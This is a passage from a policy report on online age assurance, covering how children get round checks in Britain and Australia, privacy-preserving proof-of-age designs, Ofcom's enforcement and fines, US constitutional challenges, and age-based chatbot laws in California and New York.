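The eSafety survey covered a longer period, which would tend to raise its figure, but this cannot explain why the two surveys that asked about the past week disagree. Differences in recruitment may partly explain it. Barnes and colleagues found participants mainly through parents, and two-thirds lived in New South Wales, whereas Bursztyn and colleagues used a national panel of school students.

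Bursztyn and colleagues also tried to predict whether compliance would last. In a separate survey of 328 teenagers, those under the ban said on average that 68% of their peers would have to quit the platforms before they would, but believed that only 30% had. Teenagers who stay away while most of their friends remain have a reason to return, and each return gives the others less reason to stay away. Respondents also saw those who complied as less popular.

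A revised version of the paper, *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans* (2026), reports that compliance fell to about 5% two months later. The decline fits the prediction, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that teenagers learned how to get back in and platforms did little about it. Bursztyn founded a company that sells digital wellness tools, and Duckworth advises it and owns shares in it. The company had no role in the study, but it could benefit from the conclusion that a ban must be combined with other measures.

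There is little sign so far that children moved to AI chatbots. *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) reports that the eSafety survey found no statistically significant change in children's use of chatbots, and that nearly 22% of children were on Pinterest. In the BMJ study, more participants said they had cut down on AI companions than said they had used them more. These changes were self-reported, and the participants included 16-year-olds, whom the ban does not affect.

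### How many children get round the checks

Few British children admit to getting round an age check. In one Ofcom survey, 16% of 13- to 17-year-olds said they knew how to get round a strong check, and 5% said they had done so in the past year. Another survey, in March 2026, covered 2,167 children aged 11 to 17. A quarter had used a VPN in the previous six months, but only 5% had used one to reach content or features for older people.

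The true figures are probably higher, since children may not want to admit it to a researcher. If only one in three did, the real rate would be 15%. Traffic data don't rely on children's answers. Estimated daily users of VPN apps in Britain rose from 1.2 million before the duties to 2.2 million, with a spike immediately after they began. The timing makes age checks a likely cause, but the data include adults who did not want to show a pornography site their face or passport, so the share of the increase that came from children can't be determined from them.

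Reported VPN use was much higher in another survey, which included only people who said they had viewed pornography online. In that survey, 77% of 16- and 17-year-olds said they had used a VPN at some point, for any purpose. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how many teenagers in general have used a VPN, or of how many used one to avoid an age check.

The Australian survey results differ just as widely. Barnes and colleagues found that 2% to 3% of under-16s used a VPN or similar tool to reach restricted platforms, while Bursztyn and colleagues reported 30%. The higher figure is for teenagers the restrictions had affected, and Bursztyn and colleagues asked about methods they had seen as well as methods they used, so several classmates could report the same VPN user.

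Bursztyn and colleagues also tested whether teenagers lied about using banned platforms. They used a randomised-response question, in which chance partly determines each answer, so researchers can estimate the group's rate without knowing what any individual meant. The estimate was 64.5%, almost the same as the 63.8% who admitted it when asked directly, although the researchers caution that respondents often misunderstand this kind of question. Australian teenagers also face no penalty for using the platforms, and British children may be less open about pornography.

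Many children did not need a VPN. In the Australian survey, 64% of 14- and 15-year-olds had not had an account removed. Others gave a false age or borrowed an account. Of those who kept using the platforms after losing an account, a quarter said an older relative or another adult had helped them open a new one. In Britain, a child can find pornography sites that don't check ages through an ordinary search. Most services there do not routinely repeat a check, so they may not notice when an adult passes it and gives the account to a child. VPN use could rise if regulators closed these easier routes, so today's low figures are a poor guide to how children would respond to stricter checks.

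## Limits on personal data

The amount of personal data an age check collects affects how much harm a leak would do. It also affects how many people complete the check, because some adults avoid age checks rather than show their face or passport.

Privacy law limits that data in several ways. Data minimisation means collecting only what a purpose requires, so a site with an age limit of 18 needs confirmation that a visitor is at least 18, but not their name or birthday. Purpose limitation means using the data only for that purpose, so a company can't use selfies from age checks to target advertising. A retention limit caps how long the company may keep the data.

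### Privacy duties in New York, Australia and Britain

New York's law on addictive feeds contains strict versions of these limits. The statute, *Prohibition of addictive feeds* (New York State Senate), allows a platform to use information collected to determine a user's age only for that purpose. The platform must delete the information "immediately after an attempt" to determine the age, unless state or federal rules require the platform to keep it.

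The statute also requires the regulations to include at least one method that either does not rely solely on government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the platform. A passport check could satisfy this if an outside company examined the passport and told the platform only that the user was an adult. The final rules are stricter because a platform must offer at least one age check and one form of appeal that do not require government ID, according to Inside Privacy's *New York publishes final SAFE for Kids Act rules* (2026).

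Australia's minimum age law bars platforms from making government ID the only way to prove age. It also lets them use personal information collected for the under-16 rule for other purposes only in a few circumstances, such as when the user gives specific and voluntary consent. Consent given through general terms of service would not be enough. Platforms must destroy the information once it has served its purpose.

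Britain relies on its general data protection law. In March 2026 Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office published a joint statement explaining how services can comply with both that law and the Online Safety Act. A service may process personal data to check ages if the method is necessary, proportionate to the service's risks and consistent with data protection principles, including the three limits above. It must also tell users how long it will keep their data and let them challenge an inaccurate decision. The statement sets no retention period in days, so a British service has to justify its own.

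Weak privacy rules can lead a court to overturn an age limit. Inside Privacy reports that France's Constitutional Council struck down a ban on social media for under-15s partly because legislators had not provided privacy safeguards for the age checks the ban would have required. The Council also found that the ban restricted free expression disproportionately.

### How a proof of age can hide identity

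The simplest way to keep a visitor's identity from a website is to use a third party:

1. The website sends the visitor to an age-checking company.
2. The company examines the visitor's face or document.
3. The company sends the website a token, a digitally signed message confirming that the visitor is over 18.

The company that checks the passport also sees the name of the website, though the website never sees the passport. A company that serves hundreds of pornography sites could compile a list of what each customer watches. Lueks and colleagues think this leak is very difficult, perhaps impossible, to remove completely when the check happens during the visit.

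Arcom, the French media regulator, published a standard in October 2024 that requires pornography sites to offer at least one age-check method with "double anonymity", meaning that the site must not learn who the visitor is and the checker must not learn which site they are visiting. One way to do this is for the site to give the visitor's browser a random number, which the browser forwards to the checker without naming the site. The checker confirms the visitor's age and signs the number, and the browser takes the signature back to the site.

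Neither company then knows both who the visitor is and which site they visited, but together they could still work it out by comparing the numbers they handled. A blind signature, which lets the checker sign a number without seeing it, prevents that comparison, but the companies could still compare times. If the checker signed only one number at 11.42 p.m. and the site admitted one visitor a second later, they could easily match the two.

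Separating the age check from the website visit makes this kind of matching much harder. In the credential designs that Lueks and colleagues describe, a bank or government office checks a person's age once and issues a digital credential to keep in a wallet app and use later. Some systems issue a batch of single-use tokens, each with its own serial number. A website receives a different number at each visit, so it can't use the numbers to recognise a returning visitor. But the issuer knows which numbers it gave to whom, so if the website's records leaked, the issuer could look up the name behind each number.

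A zero-knowledge proof removes that link. It convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The following example uses a method devised by the cryptographer Claus Schnorr. Each calculation keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23.

1. The wallet holds a secret number, 7. The website knows only that 2⁷ = 128, which leaves a remainder of 13.
2. The wallet picks a random number, 5, and sends the remainder of 2⁵ = 32, which is 9.
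3. The website replies with a random challenge, 3.
4. The wallet calculates 5 + (3 × 7) = 26. Because the remainders of the powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps, it can subtract 22 and send 4.
5. The website checks that 2⁴ and 9 × 13³ leave the same remainder. Both leave 16, so it accepts the proof.

A wallet that didn't know the secret could pass only by guessing the challenge in advance. The website never sees the random 5, which disguises the 7 in the wallet's answer. The website could also have invented any evidence it gains, because anyone can produce a matching set of numbers by choosing the challenge and answer first and working backwards. With numbers this small, the website could find the secret by trying every possibility, so real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long or equivalent mathematics.

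A wallet uses the same idea to prove that it holds an age credential signed by an approved issuer and that the date of birth in the credential is at least 18 years ago. It uses new random numbers for every proof, so neither the issuer nor the websites can connect one proof with another.

Lueks and colleagues also describe a design in which a phone estimates its owner's age from their face or reads an identity document, then tells websites whether the owner is old enough. The facial and document data never leave the phone. But the website has to rely on the phone's answer, which could be false.

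| Design | What the website learns | What the checker or issuer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Document uploaded to the website | Everything on the document | No separate checker |
| Token from a third party | Over 18 | Face or document, and which website |
| Double anonymity | Over 18 | Face or document, but not which website |
| Batch of single-use tokens | Over 18 and a serial number | Identity, and the websites visited if they share serial numbers |
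| Zero-knowledge credential | Over 18 | Identity when issuing the credential, but not where the person uses it |
| Check on the phone | Over 18, if the phone is honest | No separate checker |

All of these designs hide identity only within the age check. A website can still recognise a visitor by a login, a cookie or an IP address.

Proofs of age stored on a phone are more private than live checks but easier to misuse. An older brother who passes one check on a child's phone may unlock adult sites for months. If a site checked every visit and stored nothing, he would have to be there each time. Lueks and colleagues point out that stronger cryptography cannot fix this, because the credential is still genuine when someone else uses the phone.

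### The EU's age verification app

The European Commission has developed an app, which member states can adapt, to let people prove that they are at least 18 when they access pornography, gamble or buy alcohol. In 2026 the Commission asked every member state to make the app available by the end of the year, according to *O que é preciso saber sobre a App de Verificação de idade* (Ververis, 2026). Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said that the app was technically ready and that platforms had no more excuses.

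Countries can release the EU's age verification app separately or build it into the EU's planned digital identity wallets, which will also hold other official credentials. The European Commission's *Commission urges fast rollout age verification app* (2026) recommends independent security testing and announces an EU scheme with criteria for companies that issue proofs of age. Adoption depends on national governments, some of which prefer their own systems, according to Biometric Update's *EU recommends white label age verification app, but member states are wary*.

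CNA's *How the EU's age-verification app for children would work* (2026) reports that the EU plans to ban under-13s from social media and to use its free age-verification app to check ages without revealing identities. Burt's *EU Commission proposes broad scope for tiered age assurance* (2026) describes the identity wallets as the long-term way to check ages under the proposed EU KIDS Act, which would also cover app stores, games and AI services.

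Lueks and colleagues found that in March 2026 the "mini wallet" app, on trial in five member states, still did not guarantee unlinkability, meaning that someone might be able to connect a person's separate uses of it. The EU's rules for the full identity wallets do require this protection. Each country can customise the app, so privacy promises about the EU's design may not hold for every national version.

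### What companies keep

Companies report keeping age assurance data for widely different periods. In answers to Ofcom, one pornography service said that its facial estimation process keeps face images and identity documents for up to an hour. A social media service said it generally kept data for 72 hours, and never for more than 30 days. Another said it had cut the time it kept photographs from seven days to three after considering privacy.

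Some services avoid holding the data. Two social media companies said they process faces only on the user's device and receive only the result, the time and the method used. Several pornography services said they receive only a pass or fail from an outside checker. The companies were responding to formal legal requests, so they had good reason to be accurate, but their answers describe intended practice and can't show whether data remains in a forgotten backup or an employee has downloaded it.

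The Australian trial found that some vendors were preparing to keep more personal data than they needed. Without specific guidance, they expected regulators to want this data for future investigations, and were building tools that would let regulators, police or coroners retrace how a person had proved their age. The trial's report warned that this could lead to disproportionate data collection and more breaches.

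Discord, a chat platform, suffered a breach of this kind of data in 2025. It said that attackers who had compromised an outside customer-service provider might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs. Ofcom reports that users had submitted the IDs in appeals about their age. The Age Verification Providers Association, a trade body, told Ofcom about what appears to be the same breach and said that the customer-service provider's system had not been designed for sensitive data. The trade body has an interest in separating such incidents from its members' products, but its explanation fits the facts. Even if the face-scan system had deleted every image within seconds, the documents that users sent to dispute its results would still have been exposed.

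### How users respond to being asked

British adults mostly support age checks in principle but worry about taking them. One participant in Ofcom's research said, "there's no way I'm sticking my passport details in a random website". The Age Verification Providers Association said users sometimes become suspicious when a familiar service sends them to a checking company they have never heard of. Splitting the check between two companies can therefore protect privacy but make people trust the check less.

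In another Ofcom survey, some former users of pornography sites said they would stay away because of concerns about proving their age. Of these, 94% had at least one worry about personal data, and 71% did not trust the companies that carry out the checks. These percentages show why this group refused, but not how common refusal is, because the group includes only people already put off by the checks.

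Among people still using pornography sites, 96% of those who had chosen not to prove their age had privacy concerns, as did 96% of those who had ways round the checks. People in surveys may overstate how much they care about privacy, or give it as a respectable reason for avoiding an inconvenience. *Measuring User Responses to Online Age Verification Mechanisms* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead used a deceptive experiment, which lets researchers observe what people do when a site seems to demand proof of age.

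About half of active users (52%) told Ofcom that they always watch pornography in private browsing mode, which deletes cookies at the end of a session. A site that stores the result of an age check in a cookie must therefore check these visitors again next time. Lueks and colleagues expect this to push sites towards requiring accounts, which would let them record what each visitor watches even if the age check itself reveals almost nothing.

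One way to reduce the burden of age checks is to check fewer people. In its *NY SAFE for Kids Act NPRM Comments* (2025), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American privacy group, proposed that platforms turn off addictive feeds and night-time notifications for everyone, then check only users who ask to turn them on. This would spare people who don't want these features, but if nine in ten adults wanted the feeds, most would still have to take a check. The proposal would not reduce checks on a pornography site, where every visitor wants the restricted material.

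### Deleting data and correcting mistakes

Suppose a face scan estimates that a 19-year-old is 16, and the company deletes the photograph immediately. If she complains, nobody can tell whether the software failed or the picture was too dark. But if the company keeps every photograph in case of a complaint, it holds a collection that thieves would want, mostly of people who will never complain.

As a compromise, Winecoff and Cooper propose that a company could keep the data needed for an appeal, but only until a fixed deadline. They also say that an appeal should not require substantially more personal data than the original check. Discord's ID photographs show the risk of making people who fail a fairly private check submit their most sensitive document.

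An appeal does not always need the old evidence. The 19-year-old could take a new photograph in better light or ask her bank to confirm her age, and the company could correct her status without finding out why the scan failed. That would not help the next person with the same problem. Ofcom wants services to look for patterns by tracking how many people appeal and what proportion succeed. These totals do not identify anyone, but they omit people who gave up without appealing and minors who were wrongly admitted and have no reason to complain.

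Audits raise a similar conflict. Real users' documents would help an auditor find wrong decisions, but keeping them would create the risk that deletion is meant to avoid. Tests on volunteers of known age avoid that risk. Winecoff and Cooper want companies to publish their testing methods in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests with different data, so that companies don't have to release their private collections of faces.

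New York's statute requires immediate deletion of age-check data, but its exception for legal compliance leaves room for the record-keeping rules. Inside Privacy reports that platforms must keep certain records for at least five years, including whether they tried to check a user's age, which method succeeded, the date and the user's age status. A separate ten-year rule covers test results and certificates. PRIVO's *New York’s SAFE for Kids Act* (2026), a summary by a company that sells age and consent services, describes a duty to delete or de-identify the data immediately after use, with narrow exceptions for compliance and performance figures.

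Deleting the selfie and keeping only the result is much safer than keeping both. But the result is still personal data if it is attached to an account, and a thief could use it to find accounts belonging to children. An auditor can use it to confirm that a check took place, but not that the result was correct. Monthly totals for each method, which New York also requires, are less dangerous and would often be more useful.

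Repeat abuse is harder to detect without some lasting link to a person. If a 20-year-old sells proofs of age to a hundred schoolchildren and the proofs can't be linked to each other, they appear to the website to come from a hundred unrelated adults. A company could keep a scrambled version of each document number and look for repeats, but scrambling alone offers weak protection because a nine-digit number has only a billion possibilities, and a computer can quickly scramble them all and look for a match. Adding a secret key prevents this, unless the key leaks along with the scrambled numbers.

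As a middle course, a wallet can use cryptography to generate a different pseudonym for each website. A site can then detect that one credential has opened a hundred accounts without learning whose it is or recognising it on other sites. The user loses some privacy because the site can connect their visits. That may be reasonable for a social network, where people have accounts anyway, but less so for a pornography site that people visit anonymously. A company giving selected users access to dangerous AI capabilities would have a stronger reason to want their real identities.

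### Whether any method is private enough

Some civil-liberties groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, oppose mandatory age checks whatever technology they use. NetChoice, which represents technology companies, also opposes New York's rules, arguing that every user must first hand over sensitive identifying information and that the data "has to be stored somewhere".

That description fits a website that keeps copies of passports, but not a check that runs on a phone and sends out only the result. A zero-knowledge credential still requires someone to establish the person's age at the start, but a government or bank that already has the date of birth can do this without collecting new documents. Winecoff and Cooper want rules to require zero-knowledge proofs where they suit the system, because a mathematical limit on what a company receives is stronger than its promise not to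 misuse the data.

Other objections remain even if the cryptography works perfectly. Lueks and colleagues warn that a government could use the same system to demand proof of nationality, gender or legal residence, and that no technical means can restrict it to age. Legislators could also extend age limits from pornography to information about reproductive health. The most private methods may not be available to everyone. A German citizen might prove her age with a digital wallet, while a foreign visitor has to upload a passport and someone without documents is refused.

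Supporters of cryptographic checks can partly answer this concern with legislation. Lueks and colleagues want legislators to specify what a system must hide and from whom, and to require publicly audited, open standards. They consider phrases such as "privacy by design" too vague, because the makers of an intrusive system can claim to follow them. Such a law would let an outsider test whether a wallet reveals its user's identity. It would not stop a later parliament from adding new restrictions, so the risk of wider use depends more on political limits than on cryptography.

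Lueks and colleagues prefer parental controls, then checks on the user's device, and rank privacy-preserving cryptographic wallets third. Where criminal law forbids giving material to minors, as with pornography, they consider wallets the minimum acceptable method, because parental controls give the website no evidence that anyone has checked the visitor's age.

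## Responsibility, certification and enforcement

When a phone checks its owner's age and passes the result to an app, at least two companies are involved, and the law has to specify which of them is responsible for a mistake. Legislators have tried placing duties on the service, the app store, and the operating system, such as iOS or Android.

### The service, the app store and the operating system

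*Assigning Responsibility for Age Assurance* (Winecoff and Cooper, 2026) divides age assurance into three tasks: assessing a user's age, signalling the result to the app, and applying the right restrictions. British, Australian and New York law makes the service responsible for all three tasks, though the service may hire others to help. Some newer American laws give part of the work to the companies that control phones.

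| Where the duty falls | What the company can observe | What it can control |
|---|---|---|
| Service | The account, how the person uses it and what they see | Single features, such as feeds, messages and notifications |
| App store | The age on the store account, and downloads and purchases | Whether the person can get or pay for a whole app |
| Operating system | The age entered when someone sets up the device | The age signal that apps receive, and access to whole apps |

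Only the service can change one feature without affecting the others. For instance, a teenager may need an app's private messages to talk to family, even if its other features should be off by default. Winecoff and Cooper therefore want the service to stay legally responsible even when it buys its age checks from someone else, just as a restaurant is responsible for unsafe food from a supplier.

The argument for involving phone companies is that there are few of them. Google's app store holds more than 1.8 million apps and Apple's nearly 2 million, so one check on the phone could replace many separate ones, and users would give their data to fewer companies. Services also like the idea because it moves the work to the phone companies. Winecoff and Cooper attribute legislators' interest largely to lobbying by these services, above all Meta.

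California's Digital Age Assurance Act requires operating system providers to collect a birthdate or age when someone sets up an account, and to give apps a signal showing the user's age bracket. Developers must request the signal and "use that signal to comply with applicable law".

The Act does not require anyone to show a document, so the signal's accuracy depends on the age somebody typed in. A parent who sets up a child's phone knows the child's exact age, whereas a face scan can only estimate it. But if a father passes on his old phone without changing the account, every app will treat his 12-year-old as an adult. The Act also shields an operating system provider from liability for a wrong signal if it has made a good-faith effort to comply. A developer that has clear and convincing information that the user's age is different must rely on that information instead. If it has none, probably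 nobody is liable for the mistake.

Winecoff and Cooper also object to sending age signals to apps that have no legal duty to act on them. Even a broad age bracket can reveal a date of birth, because an app that sees a user move from "under 13" to the next bracket on 4 May can infer that the user turned 13 that day. They want the operating system to send a signal only on request, and only to apps that need it to comply with a law.

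Texas has given app stores a stronger role. Its App Store Accountability Act requires a store to establish each user's age category, link a minor's account to a parent's, and obtain the parent's consent. This gives parents one place to make decisions, but a store can't control what a child opens in a web browser. Some proposals elsewhere would require app stores to check ages during device setup, when a rival to Apple's or Google's store may not yet be on the phone. Such rules could strengthen the two companies' hold on the market.

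Computers are harder to cover than phones because their owners can install software from anywhere and replace the operating system. Many versions of Linux, a free operating system, are maintained by volunteers with no compliance department. A California bill, A.B. 1856, would exempt open-source developers. Winecoff and Cooper would limit the duty to phones, which 95% of American teenagers can use. But in Britain, 59% of parents of 13- to 17-year-olds say their child also goes online with a laptop. Leaving out laptops is tolerable if the law aims to make default settings safer, but not if it is supposed to keep children out altogether.

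### Certificates and information requests

New York requires an outside body to certify each age-check method every year. Platforms must keep the test results and certificates for ten years, so the attorney general can examine old decisions. Platforms don't have to publish these records, so parents and researchers can't use them to compare platforms.

Ofcom relies on information notices instead of requiring a certificate. These are formal demands that companies must answer accurately, completely and on time. Ofcom sent them to the 32 services in its July 2026 report. It can use a notice to ask about anything that concerns it, whereas a certificate covers only what was tested. But Ofcom gets this information only from the companies it asks, while New York's rule applies to every covered platform each year.

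The services' answers showed how much they depend on their vendors. According to Ofcom, 13 services said that their vendors tested accuracy, and few could show how well their checks worked with real users. Some relied on vendors' bias tests without seeing what data the vendors had used.

A certificate for a vendor's product is weak evidence of how a website has set it up. The website may switch off liveness detection or choose a lower challenge age. The Age Verification Providers Association told Ofcom that attacks with fake licences or video-game characters usually succeed only where a service has disabled or weakened such safeguards. The association represents vendors, so it has a reason to blame their customers, but Ofcom did find services that had left these safeguards out.

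The pass rate of an age check, meaning the share of users it judges to be adults, is a simple warning sign. Across the pornography services in Ofcom's data, pass rates ranged from 44% to 96%. A 96% rate could mean that almost no children tried to enter, or that the check accepts nearly everyone. Rates also varied by method, from 40% for credit cards to 96% for open banking. Many adults have no credit card, so a low rate does not mean that a method is good at catching children. Ofcom advises services to investigate unusually high or low rates.

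The company under test usually chooses and pays the certifier. A certifier that fails too many products may lose customers to a more lenient one, and secrecy makes this worse because outsiders can't see whose certificates are reliable. This conflict of interest doesn't prove that any certificate is wrong. A regulator could reduce the conflict by assigning certifiers itself, paying them from a fee on all platforms, and having a second laboratory repeat some of the tests. Winecoff and Cooper want independent evaluators to have enough access to systems and data to check companies' claims.

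### What appeals data could show

Appeals are one of the few sources of evidence about mistakes in real use. Fifteen of the services Ofcom questioned said they had some form of customer support or manual review for people who disputed a result. Others let users try a different method, and two allowed some users only to retry the method they had failed. Only six services could say how many appeals had succeeded.

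Even good appeals data are consistent with a wide range of rates of wrongful refusal. Suppose a face scan refuses 10,000 people, of whom 2,000 appeal and 1,500 win. At least 15% of the refusals were wrong, but the share would be 95% if all 8,000 people who did not appeal were also adults. The 75% success rate among those who appealed could therefore be far above or below the true share.

Services could narrow the range by reporting how many people fail a face scan and then pass a document check. They could also pay a random sample of the people who abandoned the process a small amount to prove their age another way. Separate figures for each method would show whether, for example, most successful appeals came from adults who had failed the same face scan.

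### Ofcom's fines

When the first duties began in January 2025, Ofcom sent warnings to hundreds of providers that together ran thousands of pornography sites, according to its *Enforcement Programme to protect children from encountering pornographic content* (2025). Within days of the wider duties taking effect that July, it began investigating the providers of dozens of sites, choosing them by their number of users.

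By July 2026, Ofcom had opened 23 investigations into the providers of 88 adult services. About 64 of those services (73%) had added age checks or blocked British users. Some might have done so without an investigation, since many sites that Ofcom did not investigate also added checks. Blocking all British users also counts as compliance, although it shuts out every adult in the country.

Ofcom had fined seven providers by then. *FTVGirls Owner Fined £80,000 by Ofcom for AV Failures* (McGrady, 2026) reported the smaller of that summer's two fines. *Ofcom issues a further £875,000 of fines to four porn companies* (Ferguson, 2026) reported the latest four, issued on 30 November. *Age Verification Laws* (CaraComp, 2026), an article by a company that sells facial recognition, names the four companies and puts Web Prime's fine at £400,000.

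| Date | Provider or site | Fines | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | A site that makes fake nude images | £50,000 | Ofcom |
| December 2025 | AVS | £1 million | Ofcom |
| February 2026 | Kick Online Entertainment | £800,000 | Ofcom |
| February 2026 | 8579 LLC | £1.4 million | Ofcom |
| May 2026 | Youngtek Solutions | £600,000 | Ofcom |
| June 2026 | Owner of FTVGirls | £80,000 | McGrady |
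| July 2026 | Provider of fapello.com | £630,000 | Ofcom |
| September 2026 | Provider of xgroovy.com | £730,000 | Ofcom |
| November 2026 | Web Prime, Porntrex, Cyberitic and ZD Media | £875,000 | Ferguson |

The fines total about £6.2 million across at least 12 providers, an average of roughly £500,000 each. The Online Safety Act allows much larger fines, up to £18 million or 10% of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

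Most of these providers had no age checks, which is easy to prove. AVS had checks, but Ofcom did not consider them highly effective. More such cases are under way. In July 2026 Ofcom began investigating the provider of eporner.com because one of its methods might not be good enough, and on 23 September it opened an investigation into Aylo, the provider of Pornhub. These cases will test the flexible British standard. Investigations of social networks such as TikTok raise a similar problem, because the regulator has to show that an existing system fails, often with data that only the company holds.

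Ofcom also fines companies that ignore its information requests. *Ofcom steps up Online Safety Act enforcement* (Antoniou, 2026) describes a layered approach, with one penalty for missing age checks, another for not answering an information request, an order to fix the problem, and daily fines to speed up compliance. The daily fines can be small. The provider of xgroovy.com faced £200 a day for up to two months, or about £12,000 at most, on top of £30,000 for not responding. A company might willingly pay that to hide evidence of a breach that carries a larger fine, though Ofcom still fined this provider £700,000 for the breach.

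Enforcement is slow compared with how quickly a website can change. Youngtek's breach lasted from 25 July to 22 September 2025, and the fine came eight months later. If a provider still refuses to comply, Ofcom can ask a court to order payment companies and advertisers to withdraw their services, or internet providers to block the site, according to Digital Watch's *UK’s Ofcom fines adult website over missing age checks*. These measures may matter more than fines for a company with no staff or assets in Britain.

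### Enforcement in Australia and the United States

Only a court can impose the main penalty for breaking Australia's under-16 rule, which is up to A$49.5 million. The regulator, eSafety, must apply to the court and prove that the platform failed to take reasonable steps.

By mid-January 2026, platforms had told eSafety that they had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts they believed belonged to under-16s. But one child can have several accounts or open a new one, so the later surveys, which found that most children were still using the platforms, are a better guide to whether the rule worked.

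American states can also change a company's behaviour by suing it and settling, as a group of them did with Meta in August 2026. A settlement avoids years of argument over whether a law is constitutional, but it doesn't bind the company's competitors.

### The price of a check and the price of losing visitors

Ofcom calculated a median cost of about £0.06 per age check, and every service's average was below £0.30. Setting up a vendor's system typically cost tens of thousands of pounds. Some companies that built their own reported global running costs of tens or hundreds of millions of pounds a year, though this was a small share of their revenue.

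Costs add up faster for a site without accounts, because it may have to check the same person repeatedly. At £0.06 per check, checking a million visitors once costs £60,000. If half of them browse privately and need a new check on each of ten visits a year, the cost rises to £330,000, though volume discounts would reduce it. Free, ad-funded sites earn little from each visitor, so they find these costs harder to absorb than subscription sites, which already handle payments and accounts.

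Losing visitors usually costs a pornography site more than age checks do. Several providers told Ofcom that their revenue had fallen along with their traffic, but one said its revenue had held steady because the people who stayed used the site more.

A site that ignores the law avoids the expense of age checks, keeps the visitors they would drive away, and gains some of those who leave its competitors. Suppose a site earns £40,000 a month from British visitors and would lose half of that by introducing checks. Ignoring the law then preserves £240,000 a year in revenue. If the fine is £500,000, about the average so far, breaking the law pays unless the chance of a fine in any year is above 48%.

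Ofcom's traffic data cover about 21,000 adult sites, and by July 2026 it had investigated 88. Ofcom starts with the sites that have the most users, so a small site is probably far less likely to be investigated than a popular one. This helps explain why age checks are common on busy pornography sites and rare on quiet ones.

Larger fines would not help much if small sites never expect to be fined. Making illegal sites harder to find or less profitable might be more effective. Ofcom has asked what search engines, app stores and operating systems should do. They could act against many sites at once, but a mistake by any of them could hide a lawful site from the whole country.

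### What the US Constitution allows

American courts can overturn an age-check law that burdens free speech too heavily. Under the toughest test, strict scrutiny, a state must show that it has a compelling interest and has chosen the least restrictive way to serve it. Intermediate scrutiny is easier to pass, requiring only that the state have an important interest and that the law not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

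In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Supreme Court upheld the Texas law on pornography sites by six votes to three on 27 June 2025. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, began with the established rule that a state may keep minors from sexual material that is obscene for them, even if adults have a right to see it. He reasoned that the power to set an age limit includes the ordinary means of enforcing it, such as asking for proof of age. Because adults have no right to avoid an age check, he concluded, the law burdens their speech only incidentally.

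For that reason, Thomas applied intermediate scrutiny. The Texas law met that standard because protecting children from pornography is an important interest and the law's age verification methods were already in common use.

Justice Elena Kagan, joined in dissent by two other justices, argued that the law makes it harder for adults to see protected speech because of what that speech contains, which normally calls for strict scrutiny. She wrote that Texas might have passed that test too, but that it should have had to show that no less burdensome method would work as well.

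The majority's argument is hard to apply to social media. It depends on minors having no right to see the material, but they have a right to see most of what people post online. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. A state that requires age checks for news, jokes and political arguments therefore cannot rely on Thomas's premise. States reply that many of their laws regulate features, such as addictive feeds, rather than what people say. If judges accept this, intermediate scrutiny applies for that reason instead.

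Lower courts have disagreed about state social media laws. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of California's law on addictive feeds stand. Because the law's age checks were not due to begin until 2027, the court did not decide whether they were constitutional. In November another appeals court allowed Florida to enforce its limits on children's social media accounts while the case continued, finding that the law probably satisfied intermediate scrutiny. In December a federal judge in Louisiana struck down that state's social media law.

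The Supreme Court has not settled whether states can require age checks and parental consent for social media. In August 2025 it let Mississippi enforce such a law while an appeal went ahead, without giving reasons. Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with that result but wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional.

Where a state places the duty to check ages affects how much speech the law burdens. In December 2025 a federal judge temporarily blocked the Texas app store law before it took effect, comparing it to making every bookshop check each customer's age at the door. The law covered newspaper and education apps as well as social networks. A rule for pornography sites affects far less speech that minors have a right to see. New York's rules fall between the two, because a user who fails the check keeps the account. NetChoice's lawsuit will test whether that narrower restriction is enough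 to justify checking adults' ages.

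## Chatbot rules that depend on the user's age

A pornography site can turn children away, but a general-purpose chatbot often serves children and adults with the same model. Eight in ten British children use AI chatbots, compared with two-thirds of adults, according to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026). A law that protects those children without shutting them out has to regulate how the chatbot responds to them and specify what happens when the company doesn't know a user's age.

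California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, was the first American statute on companion chatbots, according to the law firm Olshan's summary, *Looking ahead to 2026*. It required every operator to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. For users they knew to be minors, operators also had to disclose that the chatbot was AI, suggest a break every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content. A company that never asked about age could often avoid these additional duties because it didn't know which users were minors. New York and California have since passed laws that remove most of the advantage of not asking.

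### New York: twelve restricted features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, as LaCasse reported in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. The text in the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) covers any generative AI system with a written or spoken natural-language interface "that provides ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". The law calls such a system a "covered AI companion", but the definition does not require companionship, so the law also covers general assistants such as ChatGPT.

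Customer service bots are exempt, as are tools for research, technical help or efficiency, but only if they cannot respond on other topics, so a public coding assistant that can also discuss a break-up is covered. Systems that a business uses internally are also exempt.

The law restricts twelve features. A chatbot has an "unsafe" feature if, at any point in a conversation, it does one of the following:

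1. suggests that it is human, is alive or feels human emotions
2. implies that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them
3. presents output as its own opinions or as an emotional appeal
4. engages in flattery or sycophancy
5. raises the user's emotions unprompted
6. uses health or personal information that the user gave more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session
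7. deceives minors about being a machine without feelings
8. simulates companionship, or deceives minors, in some other way that the attorney general identifies by regulation
9. promotes or facilitates suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse
10. encourages secrecy, isolation or avoiding professional help
11. puts user engagement ahead of its own safety guardrails
12. produces or facilitates sexually explicit material or child sexual abuse material

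Some of these would harm adults too. Encouraging suicide is dangerous at any age, and child sexual abuse material is illegal whoever asks for it, so a company should prevent both for everyone. Others are ordinary features that many adults want. Prohibiting the sixth could make a chatbot less safe. If a user mentions a nut allergy on Monday, the model would not be allowed to use that fact when it suggests a recipe on Tuesday.

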